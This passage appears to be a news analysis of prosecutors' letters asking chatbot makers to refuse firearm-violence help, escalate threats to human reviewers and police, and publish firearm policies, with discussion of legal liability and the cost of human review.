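The prosecutors want chatbots to refuse information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun or buy one without a background check. If a user shows both an interest in firearms and an intention to harm someone, the chatbot should switch to a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot undo by calling the conversation a role play. Humans should review high-risk conversations involving firearms and refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. Companies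 should also publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them for as long as the service runs. The prosecutors complained that OpenAI's policies do not specifically mention firearms and do not require the company to alert the police to users who plan to harm others.

The letters do not create legal duties, and rejecting one of their suggestions is not in itself a crime. But they resemble the warnings Marjorie Knoller received about her dogs. If a company ignored its letter and a user then carried out a shooting with its chatbot's help, prosecutors could cite the letter as evidence that the company knew of the general risk, though they would still have to prove that it knew about that user.

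Of the prosecutors' requests, human review would change a developer's safety work the most, and it would be expensive. Even if a scan of 10 million conversations were 99% accurate, reviewers would spend more than 8,000 hours reading harmless ones, at five minutes each. Limiting review to conversations that combine firearms with violent intent would leave far fewer to read. Reviewers would then learn about particular users and their plans, so a company that agreed to the request would also need enough staff to act on what they read.
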